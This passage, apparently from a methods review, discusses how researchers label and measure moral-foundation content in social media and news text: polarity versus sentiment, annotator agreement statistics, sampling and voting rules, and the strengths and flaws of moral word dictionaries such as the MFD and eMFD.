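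Whether "We must end suffering" is positive or negative depends on the definition used. Hoover and colleagues contrast it with a call for kindness and compassion to show that the two poles express different things, so for them it is negative. Under Trager and colleagues' definition, it should be positive because it calls for moral action. It is also positive if the pole depends on the conduct described, since ending suffering would uphold Care. Appeals of this kind are common in political writing, so a coding guide needs a rule for them.

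Hoover and colleagues' definition also fits badly with their own sample label. They label a tweet as Subversion, the negative pole of Authority, although its writer wants anarchy, calls it the only way to be, and so does not object to people subverting authority. The label makes sense only if the negative pole means that the text is about defying authority, whether or not the writer approves. Defining the poles by conduct is therefore better, because a researcher can then record the writer's opinion separately.

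### Tone, approval and stance

The invented sentences below show how polarity differs from three things that people often take it for.

| Mistaken for polarity | Sentence | Polarity | Label the mistake would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone | Damn this storm, we are getting those children off the roof! | Care, positive | Negative, because the writer is angry |
| Emotional tone | Best day ever, we locked the new boy in the shed and he cried for hours! | Care, negative | Positive, because the writer is cheerful |
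| Approval | She was right to defy the order to fire on the crowd. | Authority, negative | Positive, because the writer praises her |
| Approval | He went on obeying his officers like a sheep. | Authority, positive | Negative, because the writer despises him |
| Position on an issue | Raise the minimum wage, because starvation wages are cruel. | Care, negative | Positive, because the writer supports the policy |

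Emotional words can mislead even in text with no moral content, as in Hoover and colleagues' example of somebody who wants to "murder" a dog because it is so cute. Tone and polarity can also differ in ordinary political messages. Trager and colleagues label the tweet about immigrants and the law as Authority because it calls for people to obey, which they count as virtue. But the tweet opens with "No" to illegal immigrants, and a program that measures tone might well classify it as negative.

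Praise for defiance usually involves a second foundation. The woman who refused to fire on the crowd violated Authority and upheld Care, and the writer admires her for upholding Care. A coder who records only "Care, positive" captures the reason for the praise but misses that the sentence is about disobedience.

Polarity is an even weaker indicator of a writer's position on an issue, because opponents often appeal to the same pole. "Doctors must protect the unborn child" and "Doctors must protect the pregnant woman" both appeal to the positive pole of Care. Reinig and colleagues describe this pattern in the American abortion debate, where conservatives and liberals both use Care/Harm but have different people in mind. In *Identifying Morality Frames in Political Tweets using Relational Learning*, Roy, Pacheco and Goldwasser (2021) therefore label attitudes towards particular people and groups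 as well as the foundation, and call the resulting structure a morality frame. In tweets by US politicians, they found that moral attitudes towards the same entities differed greatly with ideology.

### Negation and absence

In the council text, "went without care" describes a violation only because the council owed the sick that care. The absence of care is not enough by itself, since "The healthy went without care this winter" uses nearly the same words but describes no wrong.

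Negation only sometimes reverses the pole. A negated sentence can describe upholding a foundation, violating it or neither. "He never cheated a customer" describes an honest trader, so Fairness, positive, is a reasonable label. "He didn't hit the child" rules out one violation but doesn't describe any kindness, and most coders would want to know more before labelling it Care, positive.

Some denials are about what counts as upholding or violating a foundation. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows a Reddit comment that its classifier scored very high for Loyalty. The commenter says it is never unpatriotic to criticise the president. This is certainly about Loyalty, but the commenter is denying that criticising the president is disloyal, not reporting a betrayal or asking for loyalty. Neither pole fits well, so a coder who has to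 choose one is mostly guessing.

### Quoted and reported views

When a reporter writes "The mayor said the strikers had betrayed the town," the accusation of betrayal is the mayor's. The label "Loyalty, negative" is correct for the content, but it is misleading if an analyst counts it as the reporter's condemnation.

Trager and colleagues tell annotators to treat retweets and quote tweets as endorsements of the original message. This is a sensible default for plain retweets, but it works badly when somebody quotes a message to mock it. The guide's only provision for sarcasm is that annotators should report less confidence. One of the tweets they relabelled has three layers. A user retweets the news channel CNN, which quotes a crowd in Baltimore chanting "No justice, no peace" after the death of Freddie Gray. The earlier coders marked it as non-moral, which is right if the label should describe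 what CNN expresses. The new label is Proportionality, which suits the crowd. The retweet rule treats the user as endorsing CNN's message, but CNN was only reporting the chant.

The slogan is also awkward because it negates two words for good things, and the crowd is protesting that it has been denied justice. Reinig and colleagues recommend that annotators record who holds a moral view and whom it is about, which a word list cannot show.

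### One act, two foundations

Each foundation in a text has its own polarity, so the text as a whole need not have one. In "Maya gave her cousin the job because family comes first, although another applicant was better qualified," Maya upholds Loyalty and violates Fairness. If she had reported her cousin for fraud, she would have upheld Fairness and, in the eyes of some relatives, violated Loyalty. The labels in each case don't depend on whether the writer admires or condemns her.

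A single text can also express both poles of the same foundation. One tweet in Trager and colleagues' guide threatens Hurricane Sandy with violence if it hurts anyone the writer loves. They label the tweet Care, citing the threat, which they describe as vice. But the writer makes the threat to protect people, so both poles of Care seem justified.

### When readers disagree about the virtue

PsyPost (2010), a psychology news site, summarises Graham and his colleagues as saying that the foundations can have good or bad results. Authority, for example, can lead to "prudent discipline or blind obedience". Readers may therefore disagree about whether an obedient soldier shows a virtue. Nguyen and colleagues give this kind of cultural disagreement as one reason for leaving poles out of their labels.

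The objection is strong only if the positive pole means "morally good". If it instead means that someone upheld the foundation, readers on both sides can agree that the soldier obeyed even if they disagree about whether he should have.

Some disagreement remains because people differ about which authority is legitimate. A protester who breaks a law in order to obey God has violated one authority and upheld another. The highest-scoring tweet for Authority in Nguyen and colleagues' Twitter data raises a related difficulty, because its writer supports civil disobedience but rejects violence and looting. Support for breaking the law belongs at the negative pole and the demand for order at the positive one, so the tweet needs both labels.

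### One scale or two quantities

Hoover and colleagues call each foundation "bipolar", with the morally bad at one extreme and the morally good at the other. But they had annotators label the poles separately, because in natural language the two are "typically distinct and often independent". For example, a writer can describe an assault without mentioning kindness.

A single act towards a single person usually falls somewhere between cruelty and kindness, so one scale describes it fairly well. But a text can describe many acts, and the kindness of one does not cancel the cruelty of another. Each foundation therefore needs two measures for a text, one for the amount of upholding and one for the amount of violation. Their sum gives the total attention to the foundation, and their difference gives the balance between the poles.

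The council text shows why the balance is not enough. These are the labels from the earlier coding, counted by sentence:

| Foundation | Positive | Negative | Total | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Fairness | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Loyalty | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Authority | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Purity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On a single scale, Care and Loyalty, the two most prominent foundations in the text, get the same score as Authority and Purity, which do not appear at all.

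Writers who condemn cruelty usually value care, so it makes sense to add the positive and negative poles together when the question is how much a text has to do with Care. But a combined total doesn't show whether the text describes care or harm. A newspaper that reports only assaults and a newsletter that reports only rescues may both come from people who care about suffering, but they will give readers very different pictures of the town. Researchers also need separate counts to find out whether the two poles rise and fall together in real texts.

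### What each labelling design loses

Most of the research uses one of three designs:

| Design | Result for the council text | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Ten labels, one for each pole | Care at both poles, Loyalty at both poles, Fairness at the negative pole | Who did what to whom, and whether the writer approves |
| Five labels without poles | Care, Fairness, Loyalty | Whether people upheld the foundation or violated it |
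| A foundation score paired with a sentiment value | Care, Fairness and Loyalty, each with a number for tone | Texts with both poles, and texts whose tone does not match the conduct |

The ten-label design keeps the most information of the three, but it divides the examples into small groups. Of the 5,593 tweets about the Baltimore protests that Hoover and colleagues collected, only 17 had a majority label of Authority at the positive pole, too few for a classifier to learn much from. Hoover and colleagues merged the poles when they trained classifiers.

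Merging the two poles can hide a large difference, though. Of the Baltimore tweets, 257 were labelled Subversion and 17 Authority. The 4,424 tweets about All Lives Matter, a slogan that arose in response to Black Lives Matter, showed the opposite pattern, with 244 labelled Authority and 91 Subversion. With the poles merged, the two collections would have at most 274 and 335 tweets about Authority and would look fairly similar, so an analyst would not see that the first was mainly about defiance and the second mainly about order.

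Nguyen and colleagues chose the five-label design partly because deciding on a pole gives annotators another chance to disagree, and partly because some datasets do not record poles. These are good practical reasons, but five labels could not have shown the difference reported in a news coverage study they cite, where conservative outlets concentrated on the virtues of Purity and liberal outlets on condemning its vices. Nguyen and colleagues say that the poles are relevant and deserve more careful treatment than the paper had room for.

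*Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (2020) uses a fourth design, which classifies a concept in three successive layers: whether it is morally relevant, whether people see it as good or bad, and which of the ten categories it belongs to. A researcher can stop at an earlier layer if there is too little data for the next one. But the middle layer measures how people regard a concept, which is closer to approval than to polarity. In a society that admired rebels, this layer would classify "rebellion" as positive, even though the word would still name a violation of Authority.

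Labelling who holds a view and whom it concerns would recover most of the information that the other designs lose, but it takes more work. Only nine of the 116 papers in Reinig and colleagues' survey do it.

### Why sentiment cannot replace polarity

Sentiment tools estimate how positive or negative a text's language is. They are free and fast, and can be used to assign moral words to the positive or negative pole. The eMFD of Hopp and colleagues gives each word a weight for every foundation, along with the average sentiment of the passages in which readers had highlighted that word. *Mapping Moral Valence of Tweets Following the Killing of George Floyd* (2021) takes words from the eMFD and uses a sentiment tool to sort them into virtue and vice. Nguyen and colleagues call the general approach "somewhat naïve", because no theory justifies it.

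A calculation on the council text shows what can go wrong. The word values below are invented and range from −1 to +1. Words not listed count as neutral.

| Sentence | Labels by hand | Invented word values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council betrayed its own residents. | Loyalty, negative | betrayed −0.6 | −0.6 |
| It let the strong take more than their share while the sick went without care. | Fairness, negative; Care, negative | strong +0.5, share +0.3, sick −0.5, care +0.5 | +0.2 |
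| We should honor the nurses who stayed. | Loyalty, positive; Care, positive | honor +0.6 | +0.6 |

The middle sentence describes two violations by the council but gets a positive score. If each foundation's score is the average of the scores of the sentences that express it, Fairness gets +0.2, though the text describes only a violation of it. Care gets +0.4, which hides the neglect of the sick. Loyalty gets exactly 0, although two of the three sentences are about it.

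A better sentiment tool would recognize the middle sentence as a complaint and might give it −0.5. That would correct Fairness, but Care would then be close to 0 and Loyalty would still be 0, because praise for the nurses cancels the blame for the council. Even a perfect sentiment tool would get the polarity wrong for most of the sentences in the earlier table about storms, sheds and disobedience. For example, it would correctly find that the writer admires the woman who defied her orders, but that admiration doesn't show which pole the sentence refers to.

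Sentiment also cannot classify neutral words as virtue or vice. Hopp and colleagues made a second version of their dictionary for experiments, in which each word's sentiment determines whether it counts as virtue or vice. They had to drop the neutral words, which left only 689 of the original 3,270.

Sentiment will often work as a rough substitute, since most moral writing praises good conduct or complains about bad conduct, but its errors fall systematically on people who complain. Hopp and colleagues also provide a program that finds who does what to whom in a sentence, and they suggest using its scores to judge whether somebody mainly upholds or violates moral norms. In their example sentence, the United States condemns North Korea for missile tests. The program links "condemned" to the United States as the actor and to North Korea as the target. If the word has a negative sentiment value,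 as seems likely, the United States will look like the wrongdoer and North Korea like its victim.

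## How people label moral content and how far they agree

Most human readers would see at once that the United States is the accuser in that sentence and North Korea the accused. Researchers therefore have people label a sample of texts, and use those labels to train and test automatic tools. How useful the labels are depends on what the annotators had to decide and how far they agreed.

### What annotators have to decide

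Hoover and colleagues gave the annotators of the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus a short procedure. Annotators first decide whether a tweet has any moral content. If it has none, they mark it non-moral. Otherwise they choose the foundation and pole that fit best, then add any others that fit. A few anchor words help them choose. For example, "solidarity", "nation" and "family" point to Loyalty, while "chaos" and "disorder" point to the negative pole of Authority.

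The guide's anchor words can be ambiguous. "Betray" appears under Loyalty, for people who betray their own group, and under Authority, for people who betray their role. An annotator could reasonably label a text about a council betraying its residents as Loyalty, Authority, or both. Praying for storm victims suggests Purity, but it also expresses care for them. Hoover and colleagues allow both labels but ask annotators to apply them sparingly. They have sometimes also asked for the main foundation in each text, but annotators agreed far less about which foundation was dominant than about which were present.

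The Reddit coding guide by Trager and colleagues uses the newer list of six foundations and adds a label for *thin morality*, which covers comments that express a moral concern but no clear foundation. Philosophers call words such as "good" and "wrong" thin because they express approval or condemnation without describing what is judged, whereas words such as "cruel" and "loyal" do both. Without this label, a Twitter annotator who recognized a thin judgement such as "What she did was just wrong" as moral would have had to guess at a foundation. The label would also suit the message that calls everything happening with abortion "reprehensible", unless the context reveals the writer's reasons.

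Reddit annotators also record whether a comment expresses its moral concern explicitly or implicitly. "It's unfair that the mayor's son got the contract" is explicit. "Funny how the mayor's son got the contract" makes the same complaint without a moral word, so the annotator has to infer it. Hoover and colleagues warn that annotators who infer too much start labelling their own guesses about the writer, while those who read too literally miss much of what people mean. They trained their own annotators to look mainly for explicit signals and to infer a writer's intent only when they could defend the inference well. Reddit annotators' confidence ratings let researchers check whether disagreements cluster in the comments the annotators found hard.

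Labelling projects use the same names for the foundations, but their instructions differ more than those names imply. Nguyen and colleagues judged the definitions consistent enough to merge the Twitter and Reddit corpora with a set of labelled news articles. But the news instructions list solidarity as a key concept of Fairness, while the Twitter guide lists it under Loyalty. The news instructions also count leaders who disrupt a healthy hierarchy as subversive, which would cover the bad rulers whom the 2023 definition of Authority leaves out.

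### The two main corpora

The Twitter corpus has 35,108 tweets on seven topics: All Lives Matter, Black Lives Matter, the Baltimore protests, the 2016 US presidential election, Hurricane Sandy, #MeToo, and hate speech. Hoover and colleagues wanted some topics from the political left, some from the right, and some from both or neither. At least three trained annotators read each tweet and either applied the ten polar labels or marked it as non-moral.

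The Reddit corpus has 16,123 comments from 12 subreddits (topic forums) covering US politics, French politics and everyday moral life. Again, at least three trained annotators read each comment. Nguyen and colleagues counted an average of 42 words and punctuation marks per comment, compared with 19 per tweet. They also found that the released files do not quite match the papers. The Twitter release has 34,987 distinct tweets and the Reddit release has 17,886 comments, so two studies of the same corpus may use different texts.

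### Why moral text is rare and how researchers find enough of it

People rarely express moral judgements in everyday communication. *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*, by Mohammad Atari and others, reports moral content in only 4.7% of conversations recorded by small devices that people wore to sample the sounds around them during the day. The figure for Facebook status updates was 2.2%. Presumably, most talk is about plans, errands and news of friends, and moral judgement comes up when something has gone noticeably right or wrong.

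At the Facebook rate, a researcher who labelled 1,000 random posts would find about 22 moral ones, or roughly two for each of the ten polar labels. Hoover and colleagues chose topics that people argue about in moral terms, but still found too few moral tweets to sample purely at random. They therefore scored every tweet automatically for each pole by how closely its words resembled a short list of seed words. For each topic, they took the 500 highest-scoring tweets for each of the ten poles and added 500 whose scores were near zero. This gave up to 5,500 tweets per topic before they removed duplicates. Trager and colleagues likewise chose half of the Reddit comments for scoring high on an automatic measure.

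This is called oversampling. It gives annotators enough examples, but the label frequencies no longer describe Twitter or Reddit. Annotators marked only 30% of the Black Lives Matter tweets as non-moral, but this figure is a poor estimate of how often people who discuss the movement moralize. Comparisons between topics are also less reliable, because the sampling targeted the same number of Purity tweets in each topic, however common Purity was there. Oversampling also favours texts that resemble the seed words. The remark about the mayor's son would probably score low, so a tool trained on such a corpus will have few examples like it in its training data.

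Even this selection did not always find moral text. Annotators marked about 90% of the tweets in the hate speech collection as non-moral, which suggests that people can use many slurs without making a claim that trained annotators would recognize as moral.

A tool that looks precise on an oversampled corpus can do badly on ordinary text. Suppose a classifier finds 80% of moral texts and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

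| Per 1,000 texts | Oversampled corpus | Ordinary Facebook posts |
|---|---|---|
| Moral texts | 500 | 22 |
| Moral texts found | 400 | 18 |
| False alarms | 25 | 49 |
| Precision | 0.94 | 0.27 |

The classifier performs equally well in both columns. But nearly three quarters of the ordinary posts it flags are not moral, because that set contains many more non-moral texts that it can flag by mistake.

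### Measuring agreement when a label is rare

Rare labels inflate the raw agreement between annotators just as they inflate a tool's accuracy. Fleiss's kappa (κ) corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement to expect by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of annotator pairs who give a text the same answer, averaged over all texts. If p is the share of all answers that are "present", then Pₑ = p² + (1 − p)². Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is no better than chance, and negative when it is worse than chance.

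For a label that is either present or absent, the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) sets Pₑ to 0.5, as if the label were present half the time. The formula then becomes 2P − 1.

Suppose three annotators read 100 tweets and look for one rare label and one common label:

| | Rare label | Common label |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets where all three see it | 1 | 47 |
| Tweets where only one sees it | 9 | 9 |
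| Tweets where nobody sees it | 90 | 44 |
| Observed agreement, P | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Chance agreement, Pₑ | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| PABAK | 0.88 | 0.88 |

On each of the nine split tweets, one of the three annotator pairs agrees, so P is (91 + 9 × ⅓) / 100 = 0.94 for both labels. Annotators gave the rare label 12 times in 300 answers, so p is 0.04 and chance agreement is 0.92. Kappa is therefore low and PABAK high for the same answers.

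Kappa is more useful than PABAK for an analyst who wants to find Purity, because PABAK mostly reflects how well annotators agree that a label is absent. The chance that a second annotator confirms a label given by the first is p + κ(1 − p), which is close to kappa when p is small. For the rare label, this chance is 0.04 + 0.22 × 0.96 = 0.25, so the second annotator would fail to confirm the label three times out of four.

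### Agreement by foundation

The Twitter corpus shows the same pattern. For two of its topics, Hoover and colleagues report these figures, with the counts converted here to percentages:

| Label | Black Lives Matter: share of tweets | κ | PABAK | All Lives Matter: share of tweets | κ | PABAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care, positive | 6.1% | 0.42 | 0.82 | 10.3% | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Care, negative | 19.7% | 0.39 | 0.61 | 16.6% | 0.20 | 0.49 |
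| Fairness, positive | 9.9% | 0.53 | 0.80 | 11.6% | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Fairness, negative | 16.7% | 0.49 | 0.73 | 11.4% | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Loyalty, positive | 9.9% | 0.64 | 0.87 | 5.5% | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Loyalty, negative | 3.2% | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.9% | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| Authority, positive | 5.3% | 0.54 | 0.90 | 5.5% | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| Authority, negative | 5.8% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 2.1% | 0.19 | 0.88 |
| Purity, positive | 2.1% | 0.28 | 0.91 | 1.8% | 0.20 | 0.91 |
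| Purity, negative | 3.5% | 0.27 | 0.88 | 2.8% | 0.19 | 0.87 |

Hoover and colleagues conclude from prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) that agreement is reasonably high. That is fair for all the answers together, but misleading for cases where an annotator applied a label. When one annotator saw Betrayal in an All Lives Matter tweet, another would have agreed only about one time in ten. In the Baltimore tweets, PABAK for the positive pole of Authority was 0.85, while unadjusted kappa was slightly below zero.

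Agreement between annotators depends at least as much on the topic as on the foundation. Agreement on positive Loyalty was good for Black Lives Matter tweets and poor for All Lives Matter tweets, perhaps because the Black Lives Matter tweets expressed solidarity more clearly. Agreement on Purity was poor for both. Nguyen and colleagues describe the adjusted agreement scores in the Twitter and Reddit corpora as medium, which suggests that Reddit's longer comments did not resolve the disagreement.

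Summary figures for the whole Twitter corpus may be unreliable, because the published column for all topics is identical to the column for Hurricane Sandy. One of the two is probably an error. Reinig and colleagues give a range of 0.16 to 0.46 for the corpus, which matches the duplicated column. The Sandy label counts also look doubtful, with 971 tweets under Betrayal and none under Subversion.

### Disagreement as error

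Reinig and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between annotators in the field to unclear tasks, which better instructions should help fix. Of 54 papers in their survey that released a dataset or other resource, only 22 published their annotation guidelines, and about half of those ran to a page or less. Their example of disagreement is a Reddit comment whose writer thinks Bernie is racist and therefore thinks the same of Le Pen's supporters. Three trained annotators gave it five of the six foundations between them, and Equality was the only one that more than one of them chose. Reinig and colleagues suspect that the annotators were associating freely, linking "racist" to Equality and "supporters" to Loyalty.

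Reinig and colleagues found that annotators in all the projects with high agreement had labelled material already filtered for moral language. Annotators reached a kappa of 0.79 on tweets by members of the US Congress about subjects such as abortion and guns, and 0.85 on statements about vaccine hesitancy. In a project by Shahid and others, annotators agreed slightly less than expected by chance on whether a sentence in a news article was moral. For sentences they agreed were moral, they reached a kappa of 0.85 on which foundation was expressed. Reinig and colleagues conclude that the hard part is deciding what counts as moral.

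The figures from Shahid and others support this less than they seem to. Sentences that everybody recognizes as moral are probably the clearest ones, so high agreement on their foundations is unsurprising. The evidence from the Twitter corpus is mixed. Kappa for the non-moral label was 0.02, practically chance, for All Lives Matter, but 0.57 for the Baltimore protests.

A later relabelling of two Twitter topics shows how much the threshold for finding moral content can vary. For *A Novel Lexicon for the Moral Foundation of Liberty*, Araque, Consoli and colleagues (2024) had nine crowd workers rate each tweet on a nine-point scale from liberty to oppression, with a neutral option. In the election tweets, 82% were labelled as expressing liberty or oppression, whereas the original annotators had found no moral content of any kind in 47% of the tweets on that topic. People who look for a single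 concern, on a scale that lets them lean slightly one way, seem to find it in most tweets. Araque and colleagues report an agreement score of 92% from the crowdsourcing platform but no kappa. Agreement can be high while kappa is low, as with the rare label in the worked example, which had 94% agreement and a kappa of 0.22.

### How many votes make a label

When training doesn't eliminate disagreement between annotators, researchers usually settle it by vote. Hoover and colleagues count a label as present when at least half of the annotators chose it, so a two-two tie is enough when there are four annotators. Most election tweets had four annotators, and 61% of the labels that passed with an even number of annotators were ties.

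Nguyen and colleagues use a much looser rule, counting a foundation if even one annotator saw it. They reason that annotators who go by intuition probably miss real cases more often than they mark false ones. The choice of rule changes the corpus a great deal. The first column below is the sum of the majority counts for the two poles of each foundation, so it is a maximum. It includes the doubtful Sandy counts.

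| Foundation | Twitter, at least half the annotators | Twitter, any annotator | Reddit, any annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 16% | 41% | 27% |
| Fairness | 18% | 36% | 30% |
| Loyalty | 12% | 31% | 11% |
| Authority | 9% | 33% | 19% |
| Purity | 9% | 22% | 10% |

In the Reddit corpus, only about 2% of comments count as Purity when at least half of the annotators have to agree.

Even if Nguyen and colleagues are right about which mistake is more common, most of their labels could still be wrong. Suppose 20 comments in 1,000 express Purity. Each of three annotators independently notices half of these and mistakenly sees Purity in 2% of the other 980. The any-annotator rule finds about 17 of the 20 but adds about 58 false cases. A rule that requires two votes finds only 10 but adds about one false case. The any-annotator rule gives a classifier more examples to learn from, which Nguyen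 and colleagues also wanted, but researchers should not treat its label frequencies as estimates of how often people express Purity.

### Disagreement as information

Hoover and colleagues use majority votes to test classifiers, but they object to treating all disagreement as error. They argue that moral labels have no objective standard to match, and that consensus within some group is the closest available substitute. When trained annotators cannot agree, the link between a text and a foundation may be weak or even illusory, and further training would only hide that. The researchers write that training "should stop short of fabricating agreement". They discussed disagreements early on and changed some labels, but they told annotators to avoid shortcuts that would raise agreement but compromise their own judgement.

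The argument is persuasive for truly ambiguous texts, but it does not apply to every disagreement. Some annotators disagree only because they label different people's morality, as probably happened with the comment about Geert Wilders. A clear rule about whose morality to label removes that kind of disagreement without requiring anyone to change their moral views. The disagreement that remains is much better evidence of real differences between readers.

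In 2018, René Weber and others contrasted training experts to apply definitions with having people highlight passages quickly and intuitively. Hopp and colleagues, who include Weber, used quick highlighting by a large crowd to produce the labels behind their dictionary. Reinig and colleagues report that Hopp's team argues this suits foundations better than careful training because, in the theory, foundations are "the products of fast, spontaneous intuitions".

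But the theory is about how people make their own moral judgements, so it does not show that a quick reading is the best way to find out what somebody else has expressed. A spontaneous highlight may record the reader's reaction instead of the writer's point, which would be an advantage in a study of how news affects its audience. Agreement on highlights is also harder to check with kappa, and Nguyen and colleagues could not report an agreement rate for the news sentences they took from this project.

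Models of individual annotators, such as the one by Ren and colleagues, offer a way to keep the disagreement and still use the labels. To find out whether the habits that such models learn reflect moral outlook, a researcher could check whether annotators who care more about a foundation also label it more often. Hoover and colleagues published each annotator's questionnaire scores and politics for this kind of work, but they list only 13 annotators, too few for a convincing answer. (Ren and colleagues count 23 in the same corpus.)

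### Who the annotators are

All 13 Twitter annotators were undergraduate research assistants at the University of Southern California. Ten described themselves as liberal to some degree, one as moderate and two as conservative. On a scale from 0 to 5 for how much they valued each foundation, they averaged 3.67 for Care and 3.55 for Fairness, but only 1.96 for Authority, 1.86 for Loyalty and 1.46 for Purity.

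The annotators skewed liberal, which Hoover and colleagues expected because they recruited from a student body. They think ideology could substantially influence how people label political text. The skew could bias the labels in either direction. Annotators who rarely think in terms of purity may miss an allusion that a devout reader would catch, or they may notice religious language more because it is unfamiliar to them. A majority vote won't correct a bias that most of the voters share. The low kappas for Purity don't show whether the labels are biased, since the foundation is also rare and hard to define.

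The texts are also skewed. Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, in *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey of 45 datasets of moral judgements, point out that Reddit's users are mostly young men in North America. They also found that most of the datasets derive from three earlier ones and so inherit their limitations. The survey leaves out corpora labelled with moral foundations, but these can inherit limitations in the same way. When Araque and colleagues added Liberty labels to the Twitter corpus, they brought in new annotators but kept tweets that an automatic measure had selected for the original five foundations. Complaints about freedom that resembled none of those five were therefore less likely to be in the sample.

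## Words and word vectors as evidence of a foundation

Trained annotators can read thousands of texts but not millions, so many researchers use a program to count moral words instead. If "betrayed" occurs in a post, the program adds one to the post's Loyalty count. In 2023, Nguyen and colleagues described this approach as the most popular automatic method and often the default choice. Word counting needs no training data, and anyone can check which words produced a score.

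The inference from a word to a foundation has three premises:

1. The word has one moral sense, so it always belongs to the same foundation.
2. The rest of the sentence does not reverse or cancel that sense.
3. The list covers the words people use when they express the foundation.

Each premise fails for some words. Random failures have a limited effect because they tend to cancel out over thousands of texts, but failures that depend on the topic or the writer persist and can make two groups look different when their moral language is the same.

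### Three dictionaries

The Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD) of 2009 has 295 words and word stems. A stem such as "betray-" matches every word that begins with it, including "betrayed" and "betrayal". Jesse Graham and five research assistants first collected as many synonyms, antonyms and associations for the foundations as they could, using thesauruses and conversations with colleagues. Graham and Jonathan Haidt then deleted words that seemed too remote or whose main meaning was not moral. For example, they dropped "just" because it means "only" more often than "fair".

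They finished the list before reading the texts they planned to score, so they could not choose words to suit the result. But some of their choices look odd. "Fairly" stayed on the list although, like "just", it can be used in a non-moral sense. "Exploited" counts towards Care, while "exploitation" counts towards Purity. "Mother" belongs to Authority, and the stems "immigra-" and "foreign-" belong to Loyalty, so a dry report on immigration statistics will appear full of Loyalty language.

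Jeremy Frimer and others later released MFD2, which has 2,103 entries, or about 210 for each pole. They extended the lists with words similar in meaning to those researchers had already chosen. According to the documentation of *data_dictionary_MFD*, a ready-made file for text analysis software, the dictionary's creators recommend MFD2 over the first version. Rehbein, Brauner and colleagues point out in *Moral reckoning* (2025), a test of several moral dictionaries, that only 2,040 of the entries are different words, so some words count towards more than one category.

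A longer list helps with the third premise, but Hopp and colleagues object that it does not fix a poor initial list, since the neighbours of badly chosen words are likely to be bad choices too. For the eMFD, they instead took words from passages that a crowd of readers had highlighted in news articles.

### How a word gets its weight in the eMFD

Of the 854 Americans whom Hopp and colleagues recruited, 557 finished the task. Each received fifteen random articles and, for each article, one foundation to look for. They highlighted the passages that they thought reflected it. The researchers illustrate the calculation with made-up figures for the word "kill":

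1. Annotators who are looking for Care see the word 500 times.
2. In 400 of those cases, it lies inside a passage that they highlight.
3. Its Care weight is therefore 400 / 500 = 0.8.
4. The same division, for annotators looking for each of the other foundations, gives four more weights.

The word's sentiment value for each foundation comes from a program called VADER, which rates the tone of every highlighted passage from −1 to +1. If "kill" had appeared in only four Care passages, rated −0.8, −0.6, −0.9 and +0.1, its sentiment value for Care would be their average, −0.55. Every word has ten numbers, two for each foundation.

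To remove unreliable entries, the researchers kept only words that appeared in at least five highlights for one foundation and that annotators had seen at least ten times under each foundation. That left 3,270 of 15,953 words. Their program scores a text by looking up each of its words in the list and averaging the numbers it finds.

Graded weights relax the first premise, because a word can count partly towards several foundations. But a weight of 0.8 for "kill" is the chance that the word falls inside a highlighted passage, which isn't quite the chance that it is moral. Highlights had to be at least three words long, and almost every word in them gets credit, apart from names and words like "the". If annotators highlighted a tenth of all the text for Care, a word like "table" would get a Care weight of about 0.1 by chance. A weight is therefore meaningful only when compared with the weights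 of other words. "Tradition", which the theory treats as central to Authority, has an Authority weight of just 0.13, according to Rehbein and colleagues.

The eMFD also contains so many common words that nearly any text includes some of them. Nguyen and colleagues correlated raw dictionary scores with the number of words in each text and got 0.59 for the MFD, 0.72 for MFD2 and 0.98 for the eMFD. An unadjusted eMFD total therefore measures little more than text length. The relationship disappeared when they divided the scores by length, and anyone who uses these dictionaries should do the same.

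### What the eMFD's validation shows

The articles came from ten US news outlets and dated from November 2016 to January 2017. The GDELT Project, a database of world news, scores articles on both poles of every foundation in the MFD and on a category for general morality. Hopp and colleagues used these scores to drop any article that had no MFD words. Their annotators could therefore find new moral words only in articles that already contained MFD words.

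Probably few articles failed this test, because each had at least 500 words and the MFD includes words as common as "group", "law" and "together". The narrow period and the single genre are likely to matter more. Hopp and colleagues warn that the eMFD may work less well on texts unlike news.

They then tested the dictionary on 1,985 other articles from the same collection. The correlations below for the two older dictionaries use only the words for violations of Care.

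| Test | eMFD | MFD | MFD2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the Care score with news of killing | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Correlation of the Care score with news of wounding | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Variation in Facebook shares explained | 2.9% | 0.8% | 0.7% |

These correlations do not support Hopp and colleagues' conclusion that the eMFD predicts moral topics more accurately than the older lists, which did at least as well on both topics. The researchers argue that a good dictionary should correlate more strongly with killing than with wounding, because killing is graver, and that only theirs does. But a correlation measures how consistently a score rises when a topic is present, not how grave the topic is.

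The Facebook result is better, but all the foundation scores together still explain only 3% of the variation. Purity was an especially strong predictor. The researchers found that the words with high Purity weights were about sexual violence, racism and exploitation, and they suggest that outrage makes people share such stories. That is plausible, but most of those subjects fit Care or Fairness better under the published definitions. The annotators who were looking for Purity may have highlighted whatever appalled them.

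None of these tests compares the eMFD's scores with human labels for the same texts, so the eMFD could predict sharing fairly well and still assign the wrong foundation.

### The council text scored with the MFD

The invented complaint about the town council is short enough to score by hand. It has 28 words, and four of them match the MFD as its authors published it in 2009:

| Word | Where the MFD puts it | Labels by hand for that sentence | Verdict |
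|---|---|---|---|
| betrayed | Loyalty, violation | Loyalty, negative | Right |
| sick | Purity, violation | Fairness, negative; Care, negative | Wrong foundation, because the word refers to patients and not to anything disgusting |
| care | Care, support | Fairness, negative; Care, negative | Wrong pole, because the sick went without it |
| honor | Authority, support | Loyalty, positive; Care, positive | Wrong on the earlier labelling, though some coders would accept it |

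The MFD also misses a lot. "Share" is not on the list, so the MFD does not detect the complaint that the strong took too much. "Nurses" and "stayed" are not on it either, so it detects the praise in the last sentence only through "honor".

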